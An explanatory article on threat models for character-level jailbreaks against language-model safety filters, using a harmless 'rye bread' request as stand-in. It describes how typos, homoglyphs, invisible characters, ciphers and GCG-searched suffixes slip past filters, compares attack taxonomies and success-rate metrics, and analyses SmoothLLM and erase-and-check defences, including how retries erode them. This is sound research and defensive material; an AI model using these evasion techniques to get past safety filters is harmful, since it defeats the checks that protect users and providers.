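# Threat models for character-level attacks on language model safety filters

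## What character edits do, and what a threat model must state

A large language model is a program that extends a prompt by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and appending it. Companies that sell access to such models forbid some uses, such as help with weapons or fraud, and train the models to decline forbidden requests (refusal training). Many also run a safety filter, also called a guardrail or guard model, which is a separate program or model that reads the prompt or the answer and blocks it if it looks forbidden. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past these safeguards.

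Some jailbreaks change the characters of a prompt without changing its argument. The user misspells the request, shuffles its letters, or adds a string of odd characters beside it, hoping that the safeguards will no longer recognise the request but the model can still answer it. Inserting, deleting, replacing or reordering characters in this way is called a character-level perturbation. Researchers also use the terms "noise", "augmentation" and "obfuscation", sometimes for quite different operations, and they make very different assumptions about the attacker. A threat model specifies these assumptions, including what the attacker wants, knows and may do.

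The examples use a harmless request in place of a dangerous one. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for questions about accounts and forbids it to discuss cooking. The forbidden request is "How do I bake rye bread?"

### The path of a prompt

In the simplest layout the bread question passes four stations. An input filter reads the prompt and either blocks it or lets it through. The main model's tokeniser cuts the text into short pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with a number. The main model computes an answer from those numbers, or a refusal if its refusal training takes hold. An output filter then checks the answer before the user gets it. (An input filter that is itself a language model has its own tokeniser, so the same characters may reach the filter and the main model in different pieces.)

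Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), write down what an attack on such a system has to achieve. Let P be the prompt, R the main model's response and G the attacker's harmful objective. With a filter on the input, the attack succeeds if and only if

Assess(P) = allow, and Judge(R, G) = true.

Assess is the filter's verdict, and the judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the response fulfils the objective. For a filter on the output, R replaces P in the first condition. Character edits can easily meet one condition but not the other. If a user mangles the bread question until the bank's filter lets it through, and the model then replies with advice on breeding horses, the attack has failed even though the filter didn't block the question.

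Separate filters of this kind are common. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that the major laboratories are converging on layered safeguards, such as Llama Guard, a moderation model that classifies the inputs and outputs of a conversational model. But a filter does not have to run before or after the main model. The defence in *DoubtProbe* (2026) receives the prompt at the same time as the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the answer together with the prompt, a batch of tokens at a time. Their final system screens all traffic with a low-compute calculation on the main model's internal activations, and sends only the exchanges this flags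 to a second stage that uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

A block also does not always end in a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated checks run on every request to Claude Fable 5.2 and can stop an answer before it begins or midway. Many blocked requests then go to a less capable model, which may answer them under a visible label. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which introduced this arrangement, reported that fewer than 5% of sessions trigger it on average. Wang and colleagues' formula has only "allow" and "block", so someone testing such a system has to decide whether a useful answer from the weaker model counts as a success.

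Refusal training has also become less uniform. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a refusal boundary that tightens for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The model can therefore apply different refusal policies to the same characters sent from two accounts.

### What one character does to the tokens

A tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary of strings, each with a number, and the model looks up a vector for each number. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that an algorithm learns this vocabulary from a body of text, mostly by frequency, so common words get their own token and rarer words are split into parts. Byte-pair encoding, a common algorithm for this, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair.

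Take a toy tokeniser that has learned four merges, in this order: b+r, e+a, ea+d, br+ead. The word "bread" starts as five letters. The merges turn it into br·e·a·d, then br·ea·d, then br·ead, then bread, a single token. Now replace the "a" with a "q". The first merge still gives br·e·q·d, but none of the others applies, and the word stays in four pieces. If every other word in the sentence has its own token, the model receives:

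- How / do / I / bake / rye / bread / ?
- How / do / I / bake / rye / br / e / q / d / ?

A reader can easily understand "How do I bake rye breqd?", but the typo replaces one familiar token in the model's input with four unrelated ones. That counts as four token edits (one replacement and three insertions). Deleting the word "rye" would be only one token edit, but the reader would no longer know which kind of bread was meant.

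Real tokenisers behave in much the same way. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that replacing random characters in ordinary text disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping random words at the same rate. Some of that ratio comes from how many words the noise hits rather than the damage to each. Replacing 10% of characters affects about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9⁵), whereas dropping 10% of words affects only one in ten.

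Tao and colleagues' other finding matters more for filters. They fitted a decay rate to the performance of nine models that turn sentences into vectors. When words were missing, the rates were nearly the same, from 1.41 to 1.57, but under character noise they ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. Tao and colleagues attribute this spread to the models' tokenisers, which each split a damaged word differently. The tests used random errors in harmless text and involved no refusals. Still, one model's reaction to a misspelling is a rather poor guide to how another will react.

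Some edits do not split a word into several tokens. A tokeniser trained on web pages may well hold the typo "teh" as a single token, as Altıntaş and colleagues point out. They also trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenisers. One of the models that held up best against altered text used ByT5's tokeniser, which works on single bytes and so has no word-tokens to break. An edit can also change the model's input without changing what a person sees. For example, a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same on screen but have different codes.

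These edits help an attacker only if the main model can still read the text, and broken tokens mostly don't prevent that. In *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school mathematics problems in clean text but forced every character into a separate token. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4% of them, against 94.1% with normal tokens, and Llama3.1-70B went from 93.6% to 88.3%. Changing the characters themselves reduced accuracy far more. Qwen3-30B (without its step-by-step reasoning mode) solved 40.7% when the letters of every word longer than two letters were shuffled, and 1.1% when four kinds of typo were applied to each of those words instead. Yet Zhuo and colleagues rate the shuffled text as harder for people, so how legible an edited request looks to a person is a poor guide to whether the model can act on it.

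The tolerance for odd tokens seems to come from a late stage of training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested the same models at successive stages and found that those with only general pretraining produced garbled text when given input split into single-character tokens. The ability to read such input appeared with instruction tuning, a stage every chatbot has been through, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good answers.

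Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* that refusal training might miss a request the model understands because a character edit can produce a token sequence that keeps the request's meaning but that the refusal-training examples don't cover. They offer this as a hypothesis and leave the explanation to later work. The measurements of Tao and of Zhuo are consistent with this hypothesis, but neither group looked at refusals.

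### Two questions inside "random or structured"

Whether a character-level attack is random and whether it is structured are independent questions. The common contrast between "random noise" and "structured perturbation" wrongly implies that every attack must be one or the other.

A threat model must state how the characters relate to the request. They may be an added string, placed beside an unchanged request, or a request-derived edit, a changed copy of the request from which one can still read the original.

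A threat model must state whether the attacker chooses character edits at random, by a fixed rule, or through a search that improves them step by step using feedback.

One question has two answers and the other has three, which gives six cells. The strings below are invented, not found by an actual search.

| | Random | Rule-based | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added string** | "How do I bake rye bread? 7k}Qw;x2" (chance picks each character) | "How do I bake rye bread? ========" (the same row of signs follows every request) | "How do I bake rye bread? ,vo)Ltam" (a program alters one character at a time and keeps each change that makes an answer more likely) |
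| **Request-derived edit** | "How do I bqke rye bre;d?" (chance picks the positions and the new characters) | "How do I bak3 ry3 br3ad?" (every "e" becomes "3") | "How do I bake rye braed?" (a program tries many misspellings and keeps the one to which the bank's filter gives the lowest cooking score) |

"How do I bqke rye bre;d?" does not fit the familiar contrast between random noise and structured text. The substituted characters are random, but the prompt is still a question about bread and keeps nearly all the structure of the original, so "noise" is a bad name for the whole.

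The opposite confusion is possible with ",vo)Ltam". A reader would take both it and "7k}Qw;x2" for random typing, although a real searched string would be the result of many rounds of feedback. Some filters can't distinguish the two either. Wang and colleagues describe filters that compute a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and that catch searched suffixes because they are unreadable. Perplexity doesn't show how the text was produced, so one has to know the attacker's procedure to place an attack in the right column.

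The rows can also overlap. Vega and colleagues insert some of their random strings at a random point in the prompt, and a string that lands inside a word also edits the request.

### Why a random string cannot ask for anything

If a user sends the bank's chatbot only the string "7k}Qw;x2", neither a model nor a person could work out that the user wanted bread, because the characters were drawn independently of the request. The string was equally likely if the user wanted a sonnet or a mortgage, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it does not change the probability of any request. If adding the string to a request changes the outcome, it can only have changed how the system handles that request, perhaps by moving the filter's score across a threshold or by tipping the main model from a refusal to an answer.

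The same holds for a row of equals signs that follows every request. A searched suffix is slightly different, because it may depend on the request if the search used it. But *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another survey of the same kind, describes searched strings that are "universal", meaning they work beside many requests, and a string that works for all of them can't specify any one. In practice the request appears in plain text beside the suffix, so the suffix doesn't need to convey it.

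A request-derived edit carries the request by itself. Even without the original, "How do I bqke rye bre;d?" is still readable as a request for a recipe. A defender can recover the exact forbidden sentence by cutting off an added string, but has to undo an edit or interpret the text despite it. Edits also limit the attacker. An added string can grow longer without changing the wording of the request, while each further edit degrades the request, until the model answers a different question.

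### The six parts of a threat model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For character-level attacks, "capabilities" is too broad and is better split into access, feedback, budget and permitted inputs. Together with goal and knowledge, these give the threat model six parts.

The *goal* in all these cases is to "deliberately circumvent technical restrictions" that the owner has placed on a system, which Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, calls misuse. Some versions of this goal are harder than others. One customer wants a single bread recipe, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' paid testers had to find one strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight different forbidden questions.

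*Knowledge* is what the attacker has learned about the safeguards. A customer may know only that the bank's chatbot avoids cooking, or may have read that its filter is a list of two hundred kitchen words. A customer who redesigns an attack around the word list is carrying out an adaptive attack. A defence has been tested only weakly if none of the attackers knew how the filter worked.

*Access* means the parts of the system that the attacker can reach. Hong and colleagues use the usual three levels: black-box (inputs and outputs only), gray-box (some further signals, such as token probabilities) and white-box (the model's parameters, architecture and gradients). The attacker in *DoubtProbe* has black-box access and cannot see the model's weights or the filter's internals.

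*Feedback* is what the attacker learns from each try and uses to choose the next. In the experiment by Vega and colleagues, the attacker makes every random change independently and looks through the answers afterwards, so no answer affects a later try. The attacker in *DoubtProbe* sees the final outcome of each prompt, and how much that reveals depends on the product. If the product shows a notice that the conversation has switched models, as Anthropic's apps do, the user can tell that a filter stepped in and that the main model did not simply decline. Of the methods in the table above, search requires feedback, but random changes and fixed rules do not, whether the attacker adds a string or edits the request.

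The *budget* limits the number of tries, and it may also limit time or money. Vega and colleagues allow 25 tries per request. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which concerns copying a model by training another on its answers, separates the total number of queries from the number of distinct prompts available, and does not count computation the attacker does on their own machines. The same distinction is useful for attacks on filters, because a thousand tries at one request and one try at each of a thousand requests use the same number of queries but are different attacks. Raw counts of weaknesses mislead without the budget. Cunningham and colleagues' testers found 13 serious weaknesses in an older system and 2 in a newer one, but they sent 695,000 queries to the older system and 226,000 to the newer, so they found about twice as many per query in the older system.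 Price matters too, because Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters block before any answer, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters.

*Permitted inputs* are the texts an attacker may submit. *DoubtProbe* allows any text. Vega and colleagues restrict inputs to printable ASCII characters, roughly those on an English keyboard, which excludes the Cyrillic "а". If a study sets no limit, an "edit" can become an entirely different prompt, and the result is then weak evidence about the effect of changing characters.

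### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), and the name covers two quantities. Suppose an attacker makes k tries at each of m requests, and let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge counts the j-th response to request i as a success, and 0 if not. Then

ASR per response = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ

ASR per request = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

The second formula counts a request as a success if any of its k tries succeeds. Suppose someone asks the bank's chatbot 100 cooking questions, 25 times each. Of the 2,500 responses, 50 contain a recipe, and these are spread over 40 of the questions. The ASR is then 2% per response and 40% per request.

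Wang and colleagues define ASR as a share of attempts. They also report a Pass Guardrail Rate, the share of attempts that the filter wrongly classifies as safe. Vega and colleagues count successes by request. They use a model to judge 25 responses to each request, and the model makes mistakes, so a single misjudged response could be enough to count the request as a success. To correct for this, they count a request only if the share of its responses judged successful exceeds a threshold, which they set with the help of human ratings.

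An ASR also depends on the rest of the test. Hong and colleagues treat each result as specific to one combination of model, attack, defence, request sample and judge. They found that a low ASR may only mean that the model failed to carry out the altered request, which is not evidence of safety.

Most of the studies take their sample of requests from a few public sets. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with a method for searching for suffixes, contains about 500 short harmful instructions. HarmBench, from 2024, combines a set of harmful requests with a standard procedure and a judge model. Hong and colleagues count 18 attacks on 32 models in its own evaluation. The 2024 version of SORRY-Bench that Vega and colleagues used has 450 requests spread evenly over 45 classes of harm, and comes with a judge model for deciding whether a response complied.

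## How published classifications name and divide the edits

Researchers use words like "obfuscation" and "perturbation" in different ways, so a success rate for either is only useful to someone who knows which prompts the study counted under that word. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has a class called "Encoding & Obfuscation", and notes that other authors call comparable ideas "orthographic techniques", "obfuscation" or "character-level encoding". In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared 44 classifications of attacks on language models. All 44 covered how attackers construct a prompt, but no two divided the constructions in the same way.

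### What the schemes divide by

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes shared benchmarks for AI systems, wanted a classification before it built a full jailbreak benchmark. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) supplied one in February 2026, as version 0.7 of the consortium's jailbreak programme. The classification has four families, eight categories and seventeen leaves (the most specific labels), and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) adopted it unchanged. The families are Perturbation, Encoding Abuse, Overt Carriers (such as role-play and open commands to ignore the rules) and Composition & Ordering (how the pieces of a prompt fit together). Character edits belong mostly to Perturbation and Encoding Abuse.

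In this scheme, a perturbation changes how a request looks but keeps its meaning. In a *plain perturbation*, the attacker edits one prompt by hand. The attacker may paraphrase it or change its characters with substituted letters, stray punctuation, odd spacing, accents, look-alike letters or leetspeak (digits and symbols in place of letters). In a *transfer perturbation*, the attacker uses automated rewriting or a long series of trials to find a change that can be reused on many prompts. One kind is the "adversarial trigger", an effective prefix, suffix or fragment found by a search. *Encoding and Unicode tricks*, a category within Encoding Abuse, hide the request in another representation, such as Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits), or insert invisible characters.

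Maple and colleagues distinguish plain from transfer perturbations by who or what made the edit, and for what purpose. This conflicts with their requirement that a prompt's classification depend only on its observable properties. A reader of "How do I bake rye braed?" can't tell whether a person mistyped it or a program picked it from a thousand misspellings. Some edits also fit neither definition. If a program searches for the best misspelling of this one question, the result is neither edited by hand nor reusable. Random typos generated by a program also fit neither definition.

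Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by classifying only how a text is built, not how it reaches the model, what the attacker wants from it or how the attacker found it. Their scheme, PIAtlas, groups 34 techniques into six classes. Three of the eight techniques in the Obfuscation class are relevant here. *Character perturbation* alters the request character by character, *encoding* puts it into a code or cipher, and a *non-semantic sequence* is a meaningless string that accompanies it. This last category includes both random typing and suffixes found through a long search.

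Hong and colleagues' survey, first posted in October 2025, classifies attacks initially by the attacker's access. One black-box class, "Obfuscation and Encoding", is far broader than character edits. It covers altered characters and ciphers, but also translation into other languages and requests rewritten as code. Optimised prefixes and suffixes fall under white-box optimisation, while black-box searches have their own classes. The same suffix could therefore get different labels depending on whether the attacker used the model's gradients to find it.

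Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, looks at the kind of character operation and distinguishes four families with fifteen subtypes:

- Unicode control characters, including invisible ones and ones that reverse the direction of text
- homoglyphs and script confusion, where characters resemble ordinary letters
- structural perturbation, which reorders letters, breaks up words or swaps in unusual spaces
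- encoding obfuscation, which covers Base64, hexadecimal codes, simple ciphers and leetspeak.

All fifteen subtypes alter the request itself. The scheme has no class for added strings or for ordinary typos that replace one letter with an unrelated one.

### Prompt injection is not quite jailbreaking

PIAtlas is a classification of prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, which is the model's own safety training. A prompt injection, by contrast, is text that overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and it works because models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Someone who tricks a bare model into explaining a weapon has jailbroken it but injected nothing, since there were no instructions to override. The bank's ban on cooking is the reverse case. No developer trains a model to refuse bread recipes, so a prompt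 that talks the chatbot out of the bank's rule is an injection. (The bread question stands in for requests that safety training does cover.)

Maple and colleagues instead treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection in which the attacker wants to evade a safety policy, so they would count the weapons prompt as both.

Damianakis and Psounis exclude datasets devoted to jailbreaks from PIAtlas, so how often a technique appears there is poor evidence of how often it appears in jailbreaks. The labels apply to jailbreaks much better than the frequencies do, because a misspelling is made the same way whichever rule it helps to break. They also kept techniques that began in jailbreak research, including non-semantic sequences, where these recur in injections.

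### One question in six versions

The table applies the published definitions to six versions of the bread question. It omits the additional label that PIAtlas gives to the instruction itself.

| Version | Maple and colleagues | Damianakis and Psounis | Hong and colleagues | Sarabamoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I bqke rye bre;d?" (random typos) | Plain perturbation if a person made the typos; no clear place if a program did | Character perturbation | Obfuscation and Encoding | No class |
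| "How do I bak3 ry3 br3ad?" (every "e" becomes "3") | Plain perturbation | Character perturbation | Obfuscation and Encoding | Encoding obfuscation |
| "How do I bake rye bread?" with an invisible character inside "bread" | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Character perturbation | Obfuscation and Encoding | Unicode control characters |
| "Ubj qb V onxr elr oernq?" (each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet) | Encoding and Unicode tricks | Encoding | Obfuscation and Encoding | Encoding obfuscation |
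| "How do I bake rye bread? 7k}Qw;x2" (random string) | No clear place | Non-semantic sequence | No clear place | No class |
| "How do I bake rye bread? ,vo)Ltam" (searched string) | Transfer perturbation | Non-semantic sequence | White-box or black-box optimisation, depending on the search | No class |

Only the cipher counts as some form of encoding in every column. The disagreement over the other rows can change the headline result of a single experiment. Suppose a tester sends 100 prompts with digits for letters, 100 with invisible characters and 100 in cipher, and 10, 20 and 60 of them succeed, respectively. Under the MLCommons scheme, encoding includes the invisible characters and the cipher, so its success rate is 40%. In PIAtlas it includes only the cipher, so the rate is 60%. Sarabamoun's encoding family combines the cipher with the digits, which gives 35%, and the broad class of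 Hong and colleagues includes all 300 prompts, which gives 30%.

Maple and colleagues count a look-alike letter, such as a Cyrillic "а" in "bread", as a plain perturbation, but they count an invisible character in the same word as an encoding trick, although both exploit Unicode. Sarabamoun also separates the two, but into families that aren't in Maple and colleagues' classification.

Some labels cover both added strings and request-derived edits. PIAtlas separates the two by technique, but its class Obfuscation covers all six rows, and Damianakis and Psounis compute most of their findings by class. The MLCommons family Perturbation includes both misspellings and suffixes found by search. One level down, its category of transfer perturbations combines triggers, which can accompany an intact request, with paraphrases that replace the request. The v1.0 benchmark reports attack results by category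 without disclosing which attacks it used, so readers can't separate the two in its results. *Guarding the Guardrails* puts misspellings in the same class as short phrases or tokens, "sometimes discovered automatically", that reliably trigger unsafe behaviour.

A success rate that pools added strings with misspellings is a poor guide to which defence a system needs, because a defender can cut off an added string but not a misspelling.

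### One label or several

Maple and colleagues require each attack to be assigned to exactly one leaf category, according to the attack's dominant mechanism. They argue that a prompt placed in two categories would be counted twice, which would overstate the benchmark's coverage and make totals from successive releases no longer comparable. In its announcement of the scheme, MLCommons lists "non-deterministic labeling" among the faults of existing evaluations and says that such faults make coverage hard to justify to auditors and regulators.

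The prompt "How do I bak3 ry3 br3ad? ,vo)Ltam" has both altered letters and a suffix, and the text doesn't show which dominates. To find out, a tester would have to send each separately and compare the results, and the answer might differ from model to model. Maple and colleagues reserve prompts without a clearly dominant technique for future versions of the scheme, and leaving out these hardest cases is part of why their counts are repeatable.

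*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), an early classification by linguistic level (spelling, vocabulary, grammar and so on), observed that a single attack might often combine several techniques. Damianakis and Psounis measured how often injections do this by labelling 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. The median template used two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3% of templates stayed within one class.

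Those figures somewhat overstate the mixing. Nearly every injection contains a command, so the class Instruction Manipulation applies to 99.2% of the templates, and a typical "two-class" attack is a command plus one other device. The 23% of templates that draw on three or more classes are better evidence of mixing. Almost all of these must combine at least two devices besides the command, and a single label would leave out at least one of them. Hong and colleagues, who study jailbreaks, allow several labels for this reason.

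Counts can be reliable even when a prompt carries several labels, as long as the boundaries between labels are clear. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model assign the PIAtlas labels, and the first author labelled 300 of the same texts without seeing the model's choices. They measured agreement with micro-F1, which penalises both missing and surplus labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. Agreement was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. The class score is inflated because one class applies to almost every text. The technique score is more relevant here, because the scheme distinguishes character perturbation, encoding and non-semantic sequences at that level. A score of 0.92 is high for a scheme with 34 overlapping options, although the test had only one human annotator and so didn't measure how well two people would agree.

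*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a class of "mixed attacks" for those that combine techniques from at least two of its other groups. Each attack then counts only once, but the label "mixed" doesn't show which techniques an attack combines.

The terms in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) work better. It calls a single technique a "primitive", a combination of primitives a "composite", and a composite with every detail fixed a "variant", which is the unit that testers run and score. The bread question with digits and a suffix would be one variant with two primitives. Counting variants and listing the primitives in each makes a benchmark's totals repeatable and keeps the combinations visible. The totals for individual primitives will add up to more than the number of variants, which is not a problem if the benchmark reports both.

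### Leaving out the search method

Damianakis and Psounis have good reason to ignore how an attacker found a text. The texts in their collection don't include that information, and a filter that reads only the prompt doesn't have it either.

A success rate, however, reflects how a text was produced as well as the text itself. PIAtlas calls both "7k}Qw;x2" and ",vo)Ltam" non-semantic sequences, although only the second represents the result of a search. If such sequences succeed 2% of the time in one study and 60% in another, the label doesn't show that the attackers in the second study may have had far more access, feedback and budget. It also doesn't show whether the attacker optimised the string against the tested model, which affects the result. Maple and colleagues caution in the v1.0 benchmark that attacks optimised against one model don't always work well on others.

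One of Damianakis and Psounis' own findings depends on information about where the texts came from. Obfuscation appears in 5.4% of the templates from benchmarks, but in 69% of a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people repeatedly attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. The labels alone would not have revealed this contrast. Damianakis and Psounis could see it because they recorded the source of each text separately. (It comes from a single competition about email, so the setting may explain part of the difference.)

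A classification can therefore record the search method separately from the label for the text. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system for turning published attacks into runnable code, gives every attack two independent labels. "Carrier" describes how the attacker packages the request. "Search" describes how the attack generates and adapts its candidate prompts, from a single construction to a loop that uses the target model's responses. The two suffixes in the table could share a carrier label but have different search labels. The MLCommons scheme combines both kinds of information in one label, so nobody can classify "How do I bake rye braed?" from the text alone. The search label doesn't include the number of attempts, so a study has to report its attempt budget as well.

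## SmoothLLM, a defence that adds random noise to break a searched suffix

Whether a defence works can depend on how the attacker found the string. A long search fits a suffix to one model, often so closely that a few random typos spoil it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based a defence on this weakness in *SMOOTHLLM* and called it the first algorithm designed to mitigate jailbreaks. SmoothLLM is now mostly of historical interest. Researchers still use it as a baseline, but attacks that don't depend on a fragile suffix often get past it.

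### An intact request and a tuned suffix

Robey and colleagues write the attacker's prompt as P = [G; S]. G is the goal string, the request in plain text, and S is the suffix that follows it. In the bread example, G is "How do I bake rye bread?" and S is ",vo)Ltam". The attacker searches for S and leaves G unchanged.

The suffixes came mainly from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that Andy Zou and colleagues released with AdvBench. GCG uses a model's gradients to propose replacement tokens for the suffix, and keeps those that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. This requires white-box access to some model, though the suffixes sometimes work on others. Finding one suffix takes about 256,000 queries. The attacker therefore has ample access and many queries, but may submit only a narrow range of inputs. In the main experiments, the attacker ran the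 search against an undefended model, without knowing that a defence would add noise.

GCG's suffixes worked in 98% of cases on the open model Vicuna and in 51% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues then altered the suffixes and left the requests intact. When they changed 10% of a suffix's characters, by inserting random characters or overwriting a contiguous patch, the ASR fell below 1%. (That is how the paper's text puts it. The caption of the chart credits the same drop to "swaps", which replace scattered characters with random ones.)

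### Copy, perturb, vote

SmoothLLM needs no access to the main model beyond sending it prompts. It handles each incoming prompt in five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Change a random q% of the characters in each copy, by insertion, swap or patch.
3. Send every copy to the main model and collect the N answers.
4. Have a judge mark each answer as a jailbreak or not, and take the majority. A tie counts as "not a jailbreak".
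5. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

N is the number of copies the defender makes, not the number of attempts the attacker is allowed. SmoothLLM adds noise to the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know where a suffix begins or whether there is one. With q = 10%, each copy of the 33-character prompt "How do I bake rye bread? ,vo)Ltam" gets three swaps. One copy might read "Hoz do I bake rye bread? ,v4)Lt!m", with two changes in the suffix, and another "How d% I bake rke bread? ,vo)Ltaj", with one.

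If the judge marks the majority of answers as jailbreaks, step 5 returns one of them. The judge may be as crude as a search for refusal phrases, which counts any answer without an apology as a jailbreak. A normal answer to an innocent question about account fees would then be marked as a jailbreak, and the user would receive it only if the majority of answers were marked the same way. A defender with a reliable judge could instead withhold every answer the judge marks.

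### k-instability and the guarantee

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the suffix S is *k-unstable* for the given model. Robey and colleagues use this term to mean that the attack [G; S′] fails exactly when S′ differs from S in at least k positions. If ",vo)Ltam" were 2-unstable, the first noisy copy above would defeat it and the second would not.

Let α be the probability that a single noisy copy defeats the attack. Under the assumption, this is just the probability that the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the defence swaps M of them. The probability that exactly i swaps land in the suffix is

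C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding this up for every i from k upwards gives α, apart from a small correction for swaps that happen to draw the character that was already there.

The result depends sharply on q. The prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With k = 8 and q = 5%, the defence makes eight swaps, and all eight would have to land in the suffix, so α is below 0.01. At q = 10% it makes sixteen swaps, and α rises to about 0.78.

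The remaining step is the vote. The defence perturbs each copy independently, so the number of copies that defeat the attack follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The defence holds if at least half of them do:

Pr(defence holds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

With N = 5, at least three copies must defeat the attack. If α = 0.8, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five copies doing so are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, which add up to about 0.94, compared with 0.8 for a single noisy copy. If α = 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to about 0.32, less than the 0.4 for a single copy. For odd N, voting helps only when α is above one half.

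Even values of N favour the defender because of the tie rule. With N = 2, the attack must survive in both copies, so an α of only 0.4 gives the defence a success probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This may partly explain why a single extra query lowered the ASR so much in the experiments. With two copies and 10% swaps, the ASR fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition for defences of this type. The defence holds with probability at least 1 − ε if

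α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

The bound has been called tight, but it is rather loose for small N. With five copies, it requires an impossible α above 1 to guarantee 94%, whereas the exact sum reaches 94% at α = 0.8. The bound does show that adding copies can't make the defence work if the noise usually fails to break the suffix.

The definition of k-instability also keeps the request G fixed, but SmoothLLM perturbs both G and the suffix. The proof ignores the effect of perturbing G.

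### What the 2025 certificate relaxes

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether suffixes really stop working after some number of changes. They made GCG suffixes for Llama 2 and Vicuna, altered a growing number of characters and measured what was left of the ASR. It decayed roughly exponentially and didn't reach zero. For swaps on Llama 2 they fitted

ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

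so about 1.3% of the attacks would survive any number of swaps. Their curve for patches levels off at about 4.3%. After ten changed characters, roughly a tenth of a suffix, the two curves give about 2% and 10%, both above the "below 1%" of the original experiment.

This is why they write that the k-unstable assumption "rarely holds in practice". They also call it overly conservative, which is only half right. The assumption is conservative in supposing that changing fewer than k characters never breaks an attack, but it is too optimistic in supposing that changing k or more always does, and their data contradict the second supposition.

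Their replacement is called *(k, ε)-unstable*. A suffix has this property if, once the noise has changed at least k of its characters, the attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. The old assumption is the special case ε = 0. The new lower bound on α is the old probability times a discount:

α ≥ (1 − ε) · Pr(the noise changes at least k suffix characters).

The vote formula stays the same. (Their version of the hypergeometric formula above also corrects a slip in Robey and colleagues' printed one, which has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i).)

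In their worked case, an organisation wants SmoothLLM to stop GCG attacks on Llama 2 at least 95% of the time, and accepts ε = 0.05. The fitted curve for swaps drops below 5% at k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix and q = 10%, they recommend N = 10 copies. Two copies would satisfy their formula, because α is at least 0.93 and a tie counts as a successful defence.

The new definition averages over noise in the whole prompt, which in theory closes the gap concerning G. But the experiments perturbed only the suffixes, so the formula's value of ε still comes from intact requests. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested only 7-billion-parameter models, and they assume an attacker who doesn't adapt the suffix to the noisy copies.

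The 95% figure applies to one submission. SmoothLLM draws fresh noise every time, so an attacker can retry the same prompt. If the defence held exactly 95% of the time, the probability that at least one of 25 submissions succeeds would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. A certificate for SmoothLLM therefore means little unless it specifies how many attempts the attacker is allowed.

### Erase-and-check

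A month before SmoothLLM, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a different defence against added strings, called erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on the prompt, then removes up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each removal. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

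Suppose the suffix ",vo)Ltam" takes up five tokens and d is 20. After five removals the filter sees "How do I bake rye bread?" with nothing attached. If it recognises that sentence as a cooking question, it catches the attack, however the attacker found the suffix. The general statement is

Pr(erase-and-check flags P + S) ≥ Pr(the filter flags P), for every S of at most d tokens.

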